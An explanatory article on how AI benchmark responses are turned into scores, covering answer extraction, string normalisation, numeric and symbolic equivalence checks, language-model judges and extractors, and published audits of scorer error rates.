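# Language models as answer extractors and judges in benchmark scoring

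## How a benchmark response is turned into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions used to measure what an AI model can do. Each question has a reference answer, which the benchmark's creators consider correct. The model under test writes a response, now usually several paragraphs of working with the answer near the end. A scorer then turns that text into a mark. The scorer can be a program, a person, a second language model or a combination of these. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, from nine countries and the European Union, describes automatic grading as "often by an LLM" (large language model). The percentage on a leaderboard therefore reflects the scorer's mistakes as well as those of the model under test.

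### One response, step by step

Suppose a question asks for the diagonal of a square with sides of length 2, and the reference answer is √8. The model reasons at length and ends its response with "so the length is 2√2, about 2.83". √8 equals 2√2, which rounds to 2.83, so the response is correct, but a scorer could still mark it wrong at several points.

The first step is extraction, which means finding the final answer in the response. Benchmark authors often try to make this easy by asking for a fixed format. Inspect, the evaluation software published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is one example. UK AISI's version of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, includes an instruction to finish with a line that starts "ANSWER:". A program can then find that marker and copy whatever follows. The diagonal response has no such line. XTuner, a toolkit for training language models, has two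 extraction methods for GSM8K. The "strict" method looks for four hash signs followed by a number and returns nothing if they are missing. The "flexible" method takes the last number in the response, here 2.83, although a human reader would more likely take 2√2 as the answer and 2.83 as a decimal approximation of it. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) notes that rule-based methods usually take the last number and that this causes errors.

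The next step is normalisation, which removes differences that don't affect meaning. For example, the maths pipeline in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) removes spaces, commas and dollar signs, so that "1,000" and "1000" become the same string. This does not resolve the mismatch in the diagonal example, because "2√2" and "√8" are still different strings.

The scorer then makes an equivalence judgement, deciding whether the extracted answer and the reference answer count as the same. If the extracted answer is 2√2 and the reference is √8, a computer algebra program can subtract one from the other, get zero and accept the answer. If the extracted answer is 2.83, an exact comparison fails because √8 is 2.8284.... A comparison with some tolerance would accept 2.83, which is off by only about 0.06%. The same correct response can therefore be marked right or wrong depending on which form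 was extracted.

Some scorers skip most of these steps. UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* includes one that checks only whether the reference answer appears anywhere in the response. It would reject the diagonal response unless the working contained "√8". It would accept a response that reached √8 and then wrongly simplified it to 4.

The final step is a verdict of correct or incorrect. When the scorer is a language model, it gives the verdict as text, so the verdict also has to be extracted. UK AISI's *Model Grading* describes the default method in Inspect, where the grading model is told to reason first and end with "GRADE: C" or "GRADE: I", and a pattern-matching rule extracts the last grade.

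Finally, the software converts each verdict to 1 or 0 and averages them over the questions to get the accuracy. The evaluator still has to choose which questions count in the denominator. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* works through a run of four questions: one right answer, one wrong answer, one crash in the scoring code and one verdict from the grading model that the software could not read. If the run continues past the crash, Inspect excludes the last two questions and reports an accuracy of 0.5. Counting them as wrong would give 0.25. But if the answer from the model under test is unreadable, Inspect keeps the question in the denominator and counts the answer as wrong. This policy seems reasonable, since the tested model is not responsible for failures in the scoring system, but another evaluator could choose differently and publish a different accuracy for the same responses.

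### Why exact string match gave way

For years the standard scorer for short factual questions was exact match. It normalises the model's answer (lower case, no punctuation, no "a" or "the") and accepts it only if the result is identical to one of the reference answers. This worked tolerably while models copied short phrases out of a passage, but failed when they began to write sentences.

*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) measured how far exact match understates accuracy. The study put 301 factual questions to 12 systems. Two people judged all 1,490 distinct answers, and a third settled disagreements. The accuracy of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, was 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgment. Exact match typically rejected responses such as "Michael Jordan returned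 to the NBA in 1995" where the reference answer was "1995".

Exact match also distorted the ranking of systems. With 64 sample questions and answers in its prompt, InstructGPT scored 33.9% on exact match and 75.8% when people marked its answers. The two ways of prompting it differed by 21 points on exact match but by only about 4 under human marking, most likely because the samples mainly taught the model to answer briefly. The system that led on exact match, at 53.2%, fell behind InstructGPT under human marking.

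The same problem arose in benchmarks with images. Lu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) replaced template rules with GPT-4 for extracting answers in *MATHVISTA*, a benchmark of mathematical questions about pictures and charts, because modern responses are long. *A Survey of State of the Art Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that exact match often rejects answers a person would accept, and that some visual benchmarks with long answers now use language models for grading. Extraction can fail even when the answer is simple. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a mathematics benchmark with a GPT-5 judge, contains 227 questions whose reference answer is a plain integer. Fixed rules recovered a final answer from only 74.1% of the 95,072 responses to those questions.

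Benchmark authors can avoid this difficulty by using multiple choice, where the answer is a single letter. But picking an answer from a list is easier than producing one. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on the answer options without the questions. It still chose correctly 83% of the time on TruthfulQA v2, a two-option test where guessing would get 50%.

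### What rules, model judges and people can see, and what they cost

A rule-based scorer is a program that extracts and compares answers by fixed rules, such as pattern matching or computer algebra. It needs very little compute and gives the same result every time, and anyone can read the code to see why it gave that result. Its weakness is that it typically compares two strings without reference to the question, so it can't tell whether the question requires an exact value or allows a rounded one.

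A model judge is a language model that decides whether a response is correct, here by comparing it with the reference answer. Inspect's default prompt supplies the question, the response and the reference answer, which is enough for the judge to work out that 2.83 is 2√2 written as a decimal. *xVerify* (2025) put the cost of grading 200 maths responses with GPT-4o at $0.66, or $1.00 when the judge reasons before its verdict, which is about a third to half a cent per response. Chandak and colleagues found that a model judge adds little to the cost of generating the responses. But UK AISI warns that, under providers' usual settings, verdicts on borderline answers can change from run to run, and that setting the randomness to zero does not always prevent this.

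Human graders can see everything a model judge sees and can also look things up, as the two annotators for Chandak and colleagues often did. They needed about a minute per response on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, and about five minutes per question, with four responses each, on the harder GPQA Diamond. At a minute each, the 95,072 responses in *KCSAT-ML* would take one person close to 1,600 hours. The nearest recent cost comparison is *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), where people cost 8.3 cents per label and GPT-5.2 about a tenth of a cent. That task was spotting hate speech in TikTok comments, so the figures are only a rough guide to the cost of grading mathematics. Human marks aren't a perfect standard either, since the two annotators in the study by Kamalloo and colleagues disagreed on 13.6% of answers.

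Many evaluators combine scorers in a cascade, applying rules first and then using a model to judge whatever the rules reject. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, a pattern-matching program looks for the answer and compares it with the reference answer after normalisation. If they match, the response is marked correct and scoring stops. Otherwise, GPT-5.2 extracts the answer afresh and then, under a second prompt, judges whether it is mathematically equivalent to the reference. The rules would reject the diagonal response, but the judge should accept it. A cascade can recover correct responses this way, but a wrong answer that the rules accept never reaches the judge. Any human check comes last, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

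### False rejection and false acceptance

A scorer can mark a correct answer wrong (a false rejection) or a wrong answer correct (a false acceptance). Its sensitivity is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects.

*StudyBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores answers with a cascade, includes an appendix table showing how the rules performed on their own. The table covers 6,720 answers from one small model, Qwen3-8B, and uses the whole cascade's verdicts as the ground truth.

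| | Rules accept | Rules reject |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 739 (right verdict) | 1,753 (false rejection) |
| Answer is wrong | 0 (false acceptance) | 4,228 (right verdict) |

The rules accepted 739 of the 2,492 answers counted as correct, a sensitivity of just under 30%. Their specificity is 100%, but only because *StudyBench* assumes that the judge would have agreed with every answer the rules accepted; nobody ran the judge on those. The count of 1,753 false rejections also assumes that the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was right to accept those answers. The rules alone would give Qwen3-8B an accuracy of 11.0%, and the cascade gives it 37.1%.

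Scorers differ widely in how often they accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of these error rates, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. It also cites AceMath-7B-RM, a model built to rate mathematical solutions, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The two results come from different test sets, so they can't be used to rank the scorers.

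The denominator of a false-acceptance rate should be the number of wrong answers, because a scorer cannot falsely accept a correct one. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) found no false acceptances by its strict rule-based scorer in 400 responses, and derives an upper bound of 0.75% on the false-acceptance rate. But those 400 responses include correct answers. If half of the 400 were wrong, the same arithmetic would give a bound of 1.5%.

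A single figure for agreement with the truth can be even more misleading. Chandak and colleagues point out that if the tested model is right 70% of the time, a scorer that accepts every answer agrees with the truth 70% of the time, with 100% sensitivity and zero specificity. They therefore report Scott's π, which, like the better-known Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement expected by chance. A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

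### Matching a reference answer versus picking the better reply

Researchers use the phrase "LLM-as-a-judge" for quite different tasks. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023), which popularised the phrase, dealt mainly with open-ended conversation, where no reference answer exists. Its judge usually read two replies to the same request and chose the better one. A judge on a mathematics or chart benchmark instead reads one response and decides whether its answer matches the reference.

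In the best-known early evidence for model judges, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes, excluding ties, while people agreed with each other on 81%. Those votes were about which of two chat replies was better, so the figures do not apply to judging whether an answer matches a reference answer.

The same work includes a small test of reference answers. GPT-4 compared pairs of replies to ten maths questions, in both orders, and in 14 of the 20 trials it called an incorrect answer correct. When the prompt also showed a reference answer, which GPT-4 had already worked out separately, the failures fell to 3 in 20. Twenty trials is very few, but later and larger experiments point the same way. Chandak and colleagues had the model DeepSeek v3 grade responses to the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, and compared its verdicts with those of an established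 rule-based checker. Agreement was π = 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it. A model several hundred times smaller reached 0.97 with the reference answer. Reward models, which developers train to rate replies, also struggle without a reference answer. On *VerifyBench* (2025), they stayed below 80% accuracy at telling a correct reply from an incorrect one, where guessing would get 50%.

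A judge that has a reference answer only needs to compare it with the model's answer. Checking that √8 equals 2√2, for example, takes a line of algebra. Without a reference, the judge more or less has to solve the problem itself.

This advantage depends on the question having only one correct answer, even if that answer can be written in several ways. When Chandak and colleagues converted multiple-choice questions to free-form ones, they had to discard more than half because the questions were too vague without the options or had several right answers. For some tasks, checking an answer directly is easier than comparing it with a reference. If a question asks for any network of points and lines that contains a loop, a program can easily check a proposed network for a loop, but a scorer that compares it with a single reference network would reject most correct answers.

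## Rule-based scoring and the errors it makes

Rule-based scorers for mathematics compare answers in four main ways. From weakest to strongest, they check whether the strings are identical, tidy the strings before comparing them, compare the answers as numbers, or use algebra to check whether they are equivalent. Many programs try several of these methods in turn.

Five pairs of answers show which answers each method scores correctly. In the first four, the model's answer is correct but written differently from the reference answer: 0.5 instead of 1/2, 2√2 instead of √8, "1/2." with a full stop instead of 1/2, and {3, 1, 2} instead of the set {1, 2, 3}, whose order doesn't matter. In the fifth, the model wrongly answers 10,001 instead of 10,000. Exact match rejects all five, so it scores only the fifth correctly.

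### Tidying strings

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2021) set the pattern for string normalisation in mathematics. The dataset's solutions are written in LaTeX, the markup language for typesetting formulas, and put the final answer inside a `\boxed{}` command, where a program can find it. The reference answers follow fixed conventions, such as simplified fractions for probabilities. The scorer ignores spaces, accepts answers with or without units, and treats common ways of writing a number, such as 0.5 and 1/2, as the same. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that these rules cover "nearly all" the equivalent forms that occur in practice. That claim was more plausible in 2021, when most of the models they tested had trained on MATH's own solutions and could pick up its notation.

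Each rule covers only the case someone wrote it for. One version of the code converts the exact string "0.5" to 1/2, which doesn't help match 0.25 with 1/4. Some normalisers remove a final full stop, but they typically don't reorder the elements of a set, and they still fail to match 2√2 with √8.

Rules that delete characters can also delete part of the answer. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils*, part of a toolkit for training language models, removes a long list of units from answers, including "monkey" and the single letter "a". As printed, the code shortens the answer a+1 to +1 and would then accept 1 as a match.

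### Comparing numbers

The next method converts both answers to decimals and compares them with some tolerance. In ModelScope's code the tolerance is relative, and the gap may be up to 0.01% of the larger number. For a reference answer of 50 that allows an error of about 0.005. For 10,000 it allows an error of 1, so the scorer accepts 10,001, and for a million it allows an error of 100. (Chart benchmarks are far looser, at 5%.)

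The same tolerance appears in the code of AReaL, a training system from inclusionAI. The code includes a warning that the tolerance has "significant impact" on results for GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. Just below the warning, the programmers have switched off a stricter rule for whole numbers. Both programs also accept an answer that is 100 times too large or too small, such as 500 when the reference answer is 5, in case one of the two is a percentage.

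Programming mistakes can distort scores as much as a loose tolerance. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced Google's mathematics model Minerva, prints the code that scored a set of university science problems. When two numbers are almost equal, the code accepts them only if the gap between them is smaller than 1% of their average. If both answers are −2, the gap is 0 and 1% of the average is −0.02. Zero is not smaller than −0.02, so the code as printed rejects a correct answer, and it would do the same for any negative number. *Min-$k$ Sampling* (2026) scores MATH problems by comparing normalised strings and then numbers, but its printed extraction pattern stops at the first full stop, so it would read 0.5 as 0.

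### Doing algebra

A computer algebra program stores an expression as a structure that it can rearrange. Most mathematics scorers use SymPy, a free Python library. SymPy's tutorial page *Gotchas* warns that the ordinary equality sign tests only whether two expressions have the same structure. By that test, (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 are different. The tutorial recommends checking that their difference simplifies to zero, which handles 0.5 and 2√2 and rejects 10,001. This test can fail because no method can decide equality for every possible pair of expressions. More common problems are that the program must first convert the LaTeX into an expression, and that it cannot usefully subtract some answers, such as sets.

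Math-Verify, from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, adds special handling for such cases. According to *Math-Verify*, the program first searches the response using patterns for answer formats, from the most specific to the least. It converts what it finds into a SymPy expression, then chooses a comparison to suit the type of answer. For example, it compares sets and matrices element by element, and numbers to a chosen precision.

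Math-Verify's comparison is deliberately asymmetric in some cases. It accepts the interval (1, 2) when the reference answer is the inequality 1 < x < 2, but it rejects the inequality when the reference answer is the interval, because a model asked to solve an inequality could otherwise get credit by copying the question.

The table below gives each method's result for the five pairs. These results assume that the scorer removes the full stop before comparing strings, comparing numbers or doing algebra, and that the numeric method can parse fractions but not roots.

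| Reference answer | Model's answer | Exact match | Tidied strings | Numbers within 0.01% | SymPy subtraction | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | rejects | depends on the rules | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| √8 | 2√2 | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| 1/2 | 1/2. | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| {1, 2, 3} | {3, 1, 2} | rejects | rejects | rejects | no verdict | should accept |
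| 10,000 | 10,001 (wrong) | rejects | rejects | accepts | rejects | rejects |

The Math-Verify column combines the program's documentation with two published tests. In *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), Math-Verify accepted 0.5 for 1/2 and 2√2 for √8. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, found that it rejected all wrong answers that were off by one, but also rejected the correct answer 1/2 when it was followed by a full stop. The documentation lists dots among the details that Math-Verify cleans up, so either the cleaning missed this case or the program failed to find the answer.

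Real responses can also be awkward in ways these pairs don't show. In one example from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), the reference answer was a list of ten whole numbers. Math-Verify rejected a response that gave all ten but split them between two boxes. OpenAI's o3, acting as a judge, accepted it.

### When the scorer misreads the reference answer

All of these methods depend on reading the reference answer correctly, a step evaluators can easily overlook because the reference answer is supposed to be the fixed standard. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, compared five rule-based scorers before using one to train their own models. They found that passing a reference answer directly to Math-Verify's parser can change the expression, and they called wrapping the answer in `\boxed{}` first a "crucial step". They dropped another scorer that lost the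 exponent when parsing a². They checked only a small sample by hand and gave no error rates, so it is hard to say how often these parsing errors occur.

ModelScope's code can change a reference answer because it runs the reference through the same extraction function as the response. If the function finds neither a box nor a phrase like "the answer is", it takes the last number in the text. A bare reference answer of `\frac{1}{2}`, which is LaTeX for one half, therefore becomes 2. The scorer would then reject a boxed 1/2 and accept a boxed 2. This mistake affects every model in the same way on that question, so comparing models would not reveal it.

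### Xin's audit of four scorers

Xin tested scorers without using any model responses. The method rewrites a reference answer in a way that cannot change its meaning, such as adding a space or writing 1/3 as 12/36, and gives the scorer both versions. Any rejection must be a false rejection, so nobody has to check the verdict. Adding 1 to the reference answer instead tests for false acceptance.

The audit applied 43 transformations to 4,990 reference answers. GSM8K, MATH and a training collection called Big-Math supplied 2,990 of them. Xin created the other 2,000 because only 0.1% of the real answers were sets or intervals. The four scorers were a string normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project, a cascade that tries string matching, then numerical matching within 0.01%, then SymPy, and Math-Verify in two settings. One setting looks for LaTeX and the other for plain expressions such as 1/2.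 The four scorers gave 307,420 verdicts in total.

The first column of figures below gives the headline result, the share of equivalent rewrites that each scorer accepted. The second compares all scorers on the same set of rewrites, using Xin's counts for each category. The third repeats the first but leaves out the made-up reference answers.

| Scorer | Headline acceptance | All 31,266 rewrites | Real reference answers only |
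|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | about 87% | 87.8% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | 88.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 79.9% | 84.1% |
| Math-Verify, plain setting | 53.8% | about 42% | 57.5% |

The headline figures are not fully comparable. Xin describes the inputs as identical, but each figure excludes the kinds of rewriting that Xin judges the scorer was never meant to handle. The string normaliser's figure excludes sets and unreduced fractions, all of which it rejects. Counting them brings the normaliser level with the cascade. When only real reference answers are used, the cascade moves slightly ahead, although Xin writes that the order stays the same. The wide gap between these two scorers and the plain setting of Math-Verify remains after all of these changes.

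The cascade and the string normaliser have similar totals but make different errors. The cascade accepted every rewrite it gave a verdict on, and failed to read the answer in the remaining 12.7% of cases. The string normaliser always gave a verdict, and its errors were all false rejections. An evaluator who drops scoring failures from the denominator, as Inspect does by default, would see no false rejections from the cascade in this test.

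The two settings of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. That figure includes categories the plain setting isn't meant to handle, so it partly measures the effect of using the wrong setting for the data. Xin calls the LaTeX setting the library's default, but according to Hugging Face's documentation, the default uses both settings together. That default may therefore produce fewer rejections than either row of the table suggests.

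Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the LaTeX setting's failures and 74.1% of the plain setting's. Xin concludes that untidy strings are the main problem and that difficult LaTeX matters much less. The mix of tests explains much of this, since half of the 31,266 rewrites changed whitespace or punctuation and only 634 involved sets. The LaTeX setting rejected the two kinds at almost the same rate, 37.2% for whitespace and punctuation and 37.5% for sets. Cleaning up strings would still be an easy improvement, because removing a full stop is much simpler than adding support for new notation.

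The clearest result came from the test for false acceptance, in which Xin added 1 to whole-number reference answers and submitted the results to the scorers as answers. The string normaliser and both settings of Math-Verify rejected all of them. The cascade rejected every one when the reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 upwards, as its 0.01% tolerance implies. Its overall false-acceptance rate of 16.0% mostly reflects how many large numbers were in the test. This error could not occur on a benchmark whose answers never exceed 999, but on counting problems with answers in the millions, the cascade would accept any wrong answer within 0.01% of the correct one. By contrast, in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), a language model given similar constructed cases, including stray punctuation and whole numbers off by one, made mistakes only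 on empty answers.

Xin did not measure the effect on any model's score, and the acceptance rates can't be used to estimate it, because models do not produce all 43 kinds of rewriting equally often. Many of the stray full stops would never reach the comparison in practice, because a model that boxes its answer usually puts the full stop outside the box. Real responses give a better picture of typical performance. *Checking the Checkers* reports an average sensitivity of 0.86 to 0.93 for rule-based scorers on mathematics. The audit is more useful as a list of specific faults to look for before a benchmark run.

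### How far the rules can move a real score

In the largest published correction of this kind, Hugging Face rescored all 3,751 models on its public leaderboard in February 2025, using 1,324 of the hardest MATH problems (*Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify*, 2025). The old scorer required a fixed closing sentence, "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct.", and then processed the answer with SymPy. With Math-Verify, the average score rose by 4.66 points. The scores of Qwen models more than doubled, and those of DeepSeek models almost tripled because they usually boxed their answers, which the old scorer couldn't read. Some models rose 200 places or more on the overall leaderboard.

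*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* separates the effect of finding the answer in a response from the effect of comparing it with the reference answer. It used two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on MATH-500, with eight responses to each of the 500 problems. The prompt asked for a last line beginning "Answer:", but the models had developed a habit of boxing their answers during training. Three scorers marked the same responses. The first looked only for "Answer:" and compared normalised strings, the second also looked inside boxes, and the third was Math-Verify.

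| Model and benchmark | "Answer:" line only | Boxes as well | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 18.55% | 78.15% | 96.35% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 35.05% | 71.73% | 94.53% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 5.00% | 73.33% | 75.83% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 2.08% | 76.67% | 80.00% |

For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the total swing is 77.8 points. Looking for answers inside boxes accounts for 59.6 points, about three quarters. Switching to Math-Verify adds the other 18.2, which the analysis attributes to symbolic equivalence. Its examples include 2√2 and √8, and x² − 2x + 1 where the reference answer is (x − 1)².

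Symbolic equivalence probably explains most of those 18.2 points, but not quite all, because the last step also introduces Math-Verify's own way of finding the answer. The AIME results give a rough idea of how much that second change matters. Every answer in the AIME competition is a whole number, so there is little need for symbolic comparison, yet switching to Math-Verify still added 2.5 points for the smaller model and 3.3 for the larger one. Nobody checked by hand that the newly accepted answers were correct.

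An 18-point gain is also much larger than the one Minerva's developers saw in 2022, when adding SymPy to their scoring improved results on MATH by about 1%. Minerva's prompt contained four worked examples in the expected notation, which the model could copy. Minerva also got far fewer problems right, so a string comparison had fewer correct answers to reject.

The choice of scorer can even reverse the apparent effect of training. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* also scored Qwen3-8B after training that made its responses shorter and its notation plainer. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 18.55% to 84.97% under the first scorer but fell from 96.35% to 93.00% under Math-Verify. Almost all of the gain under the first scorer came from a change in how the model wrote its answers, so reporting that result alone would wrongly suggest a huge improvement in mathematics.

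### Is a missed format a wrong answer?

Qwen3-8B's score of 18.55% could be considered fair, because the prompt told the model how to format its answer and it often didn't comply.

Hugging Face, by contrast, argues that marking a correct answer wrong because of its format is a problem if the purpose is to measure a model's mathematical ability. Its own leaderboard strongly supports this position, because the old scorer required a particular sentence that models were shown only in five worked examples in the prompt. If a model solved the problem but boxed the answer instead of writing that sentence, its score was a poor measure of its mathematical ability.

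People who count a missed format as a failure tend to build that view into a prompt or a scorer without arguing for it at length. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large suite of benchmarks, introduces MATH problems with the instruction "Simplify your answer as much as possible." A model that replies 12/36 has not followed the instruction, even though SymPy would accept 12/36 as equal to 1/3. Hugging Face recommends stricter settings when Math-Verify provides the reward during training, so that models learn to write valid LaTeX. Format also matters in practice because a correct number in the wrong place may be useless if another program has to read the answer.

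The case for strict scoring seems good when the required form is part of the mathematics, as with a simplified fraction, but it is much weaker when the format only helps the scorer find the answer. If a score is meant to measure mathematical ability, the evaluator should accept the answer wherever it appears and report format compliance separately. An evaluator who wants a single strict score should at least state the format plainly in the prompt.

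Strict scoring can also reject correct answers given in the format that the prompt requests. After the training that shortened its responses, Qwen3-8B more often ended with only the requested "Answer:" line. Math-Verify could not read that line when the answer was a word such as "Evelyn" or a multiple-choice letter, so it gave these correct responses no marks. Adding a second pass that looked for the line recovered 129 of the 4,000 responses, or 3.23 points, which was nearly all of the 3.35 points that the model had appeared to lose.

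## Extracting the final answer with a language model

Some evaluators use a language model only to copy out the final answer from a response. A program then compares that answer with the reference answer. The language model handles long and untidy responses, and the comparison stays as easy to inspect as in any rule-based scorer.

Fixed rules handle such responses much worse for some models than for others. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, a pattern-matching parser failed on 47.4% of responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model but only 3.3% from a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. At these rates, the Llama model would score far lower even if both models gave equally many correct answers.

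An extraction rule may return something other than the model's final answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) had Qwen3-8B answer the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K once, then scored the same responses with three extraction rules. Taking the last number gave 90.37% accuracy, and taking the number after four hash signs gave 87.87%. A looser search for stock phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%, probably because worked solutions contain many equals signs followed by intermediate results.

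### MathVista's three stages

The best-known early protocol for extracting answers with a language model is the one Lu and colleagues designed for MathVista in 2023. In the first stage, the tested model receives the question with one of five instructions about the form of the answer: an option letter, a whole number, a number with one decimal place, a number with two decimal places, or a list.

In the second stage, GPT-4 receives the extraction prompt. The prompt opens with a short description of the task, which is to extract the answer from the response and type it at the end. Five worked examples follow, one for each type of answer. Each example contains the instruction given to the tested model, the question, a response and the extracted answer.

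| Type of answer | Response in the worked example | Extracted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole number | The number missing in the sequence is 14. | 14 |
| One decimal place | The fraction facing the camera is 0.6, meaning six out of ten. | 0.6 |
| Two decimal places | Luca needs $1.45 to buy the sweets. | 1.45 |
| List | The graph peaked between 2007 and 2008. | [2007, 2008] |
| Option letter | The correct answer is (B) 8/11. | B |

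(The table shortens some of the responses.) The examples don't include reference answers, so they don't bias GPT-4 towards the correct answer. Other benchmarks, such as CharXiv for charts, extract and judge in one call that includes the reference answer. MathVista's first example appears to come from a puzzle whose correct answer is 40, so it demonstrates copying a wrong answer, as an extractor should. The list example goes slightly beyond copying, because it turns a phrase into a Python list. All five responses are single sentences with one clear answer, so the examples don't cover refusals, changes of mind or responses that stop halfway.

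In the third stage, a program converts the extracted text to the required type and compares it with the reference answer. This works well for MathVista because every answer is an option, a number, or a list of numbers. On a benchmark with algebraic answers, the program would still have to determine whether 2√2 equals √8, and it would be prone to all the comparison errors of rule-based scoring.

### What a check of 200 examples can show

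Lu and colleagues support their use of GPT-4 with a preliminary study of 200 examples, in which it extracted answers with more than 99.5% accuracy. One mistake would make the accuracy exactly 99.5%, so the claim implies that GPT-4 made none.

Finding no errors in 200 extractions doesn't show that an extractor's true error rate is below 0.5%. If the true rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in 200 extractions is (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which is about 37% for p = 0.5%. The chance falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%, so 1.5% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same limit. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below 0.5% would take about 600 extractions without an error.

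An error rate of 1.5% would mean 15 bad extractions on MathVista's 1,000-question validation set. That is small next to the 15.1 points that separated the two best models in 2023, GPT-4V and Google's Bard, but it could reverse the ranking of two models one point apart.

The calculation also assumes that the 200 examples were drawn at random from all the responses and that the error rate is the same across them. But the parser failures above suggest that some models' responses are much harder to read than others'. If the sample had covered MathVista's 12 models evenly, it would have included about 17 responses from each, and 17 extractions without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 16% for that model.

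### How an extractor fails

Some responses give several candidate answers. *xFinder* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that had to choose where to go for a grape. It replied "The answer is winery / fruit stand / field / kitchen / food", which was the full list of options. The correct label is "no valid answer", because an extractor that returned one option would be making a choice the tested model had not made.

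Contradictory answers are harder to handle. In one MathVista response, Bard calculated a length of 11.0 cm and called it "answer choice (D)", although option D was 5 cm. Lu and colleagues recorded the answer as D. Yu and colleagues told their annotators to label a response as having no valid answer when the option letter and the content beside it don't match. The correct option was A, so Bard was wrong under both conventions. If it had been D, Bard would have been marked correct only under the first.

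A response may also revise its answer. Evaluators usually take the later answer if the response clearly rejects the earlier one, but fixed rules often miss the rejection. The rules in OpenCompass, an evaluation toolkit, extracted A from a response that began "(A) is not the answer" and settled on D. Language models can miss revisions too. *LogicSkills* (2026), a formal reasoning benchmark that uses a model as its extractor, describes a case in which the response changed part of its solution midway and the extractor missed the change. A hedged answer such as "probably 12, but possibly 14" is even harder to extract because the response never withdraws either number. The evaluator needs a rule for such cases and has to state it in the extraction prompt.

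Truncation is a problem when a response reaches its length limit before giving an answer. Suppose a response about the diagonal of a square with sides of length 2 stops at "2² + 2² = 8, so the diagonal is". The extractor should return nothing. A last-number rule would return 8, and a language model might finish the sentence with √8 and earn the tested model a mark for an answer it never gave. *Inference for Reasoning Models* capped responses at 512 tokens (words or parts of words) in its GSM8K experiment, so some of the extracted numbers behind its 90.37% figure may come from unfinished working.

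Refusals also contain no answer. When a MathVista question asked for the age gap between two people in a picture, Bard replied that it couldn't help with images of people. Lu and colleagues recorded "N/A" and counted the response as wrong.

Other evaluators treat missing answers differently. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), a comparison of small models on mathematics, reports extraction failures separately from wrong answers but counts both as incorrect. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) excludes extraction failures from its accuracy figures, arguing that they reflect problems with the tested model and not with the parser. That seems to be a reason to count them as incorrect, because if the tested model is at fault, excluding them removes its failures from the score.

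In the same study, a rule-based parser failed on 1.3% of 500 responses checked by hand. The reported causes were contradictory answers (47% of failures), answers buried in very long text (31%) and output such as endless repetition (22%). But 1.3% of 500 is six or seven responses, too few to produce those percentages, so the breakdown probably comes from a larger set.

### When the extractor solves the problem

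The errors above mostly lower the tested model's score, but an extractor that solves the problem or corrects the answer instead of copying it can raise the score. In another MathVista response, Bard correctly calculated the sine of an angle as 8/10 but then simplified it to 3/5. The reference answer is 4/5. If the extractor copies 3/5, the response gets no credit, but if it corrects the mistake and returns 4/5, the program accepts the answer. A stronger extractor model doesn't obviously help, since it can solve more of the questions itself.

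It isn't always clear how much an extractor should change an answer. The extractor in *LogicSkills* also had to put answers into a standard format, and in one case it copied a malformed formula accurately but didn't repair it. *LogicSkills* classes this as a normalisation failure, but repairing the formula could have given the tested model credit for something it didn't write.

*Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) proposes having the tested model restate its own answer. After a reasoning model has finished, a second call gives it the original question, its previous output and the prefix "Answer:", with reasoning switched off. The short reply is much easier to parse. However, the model generates a new answer instead of just copying the old one, so it could complete unfinished working or correct a slip. The resulting score is reasonable for the model plus one extra call, but it isn't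 directly comparable with a score based on the answer extracted from the first response.

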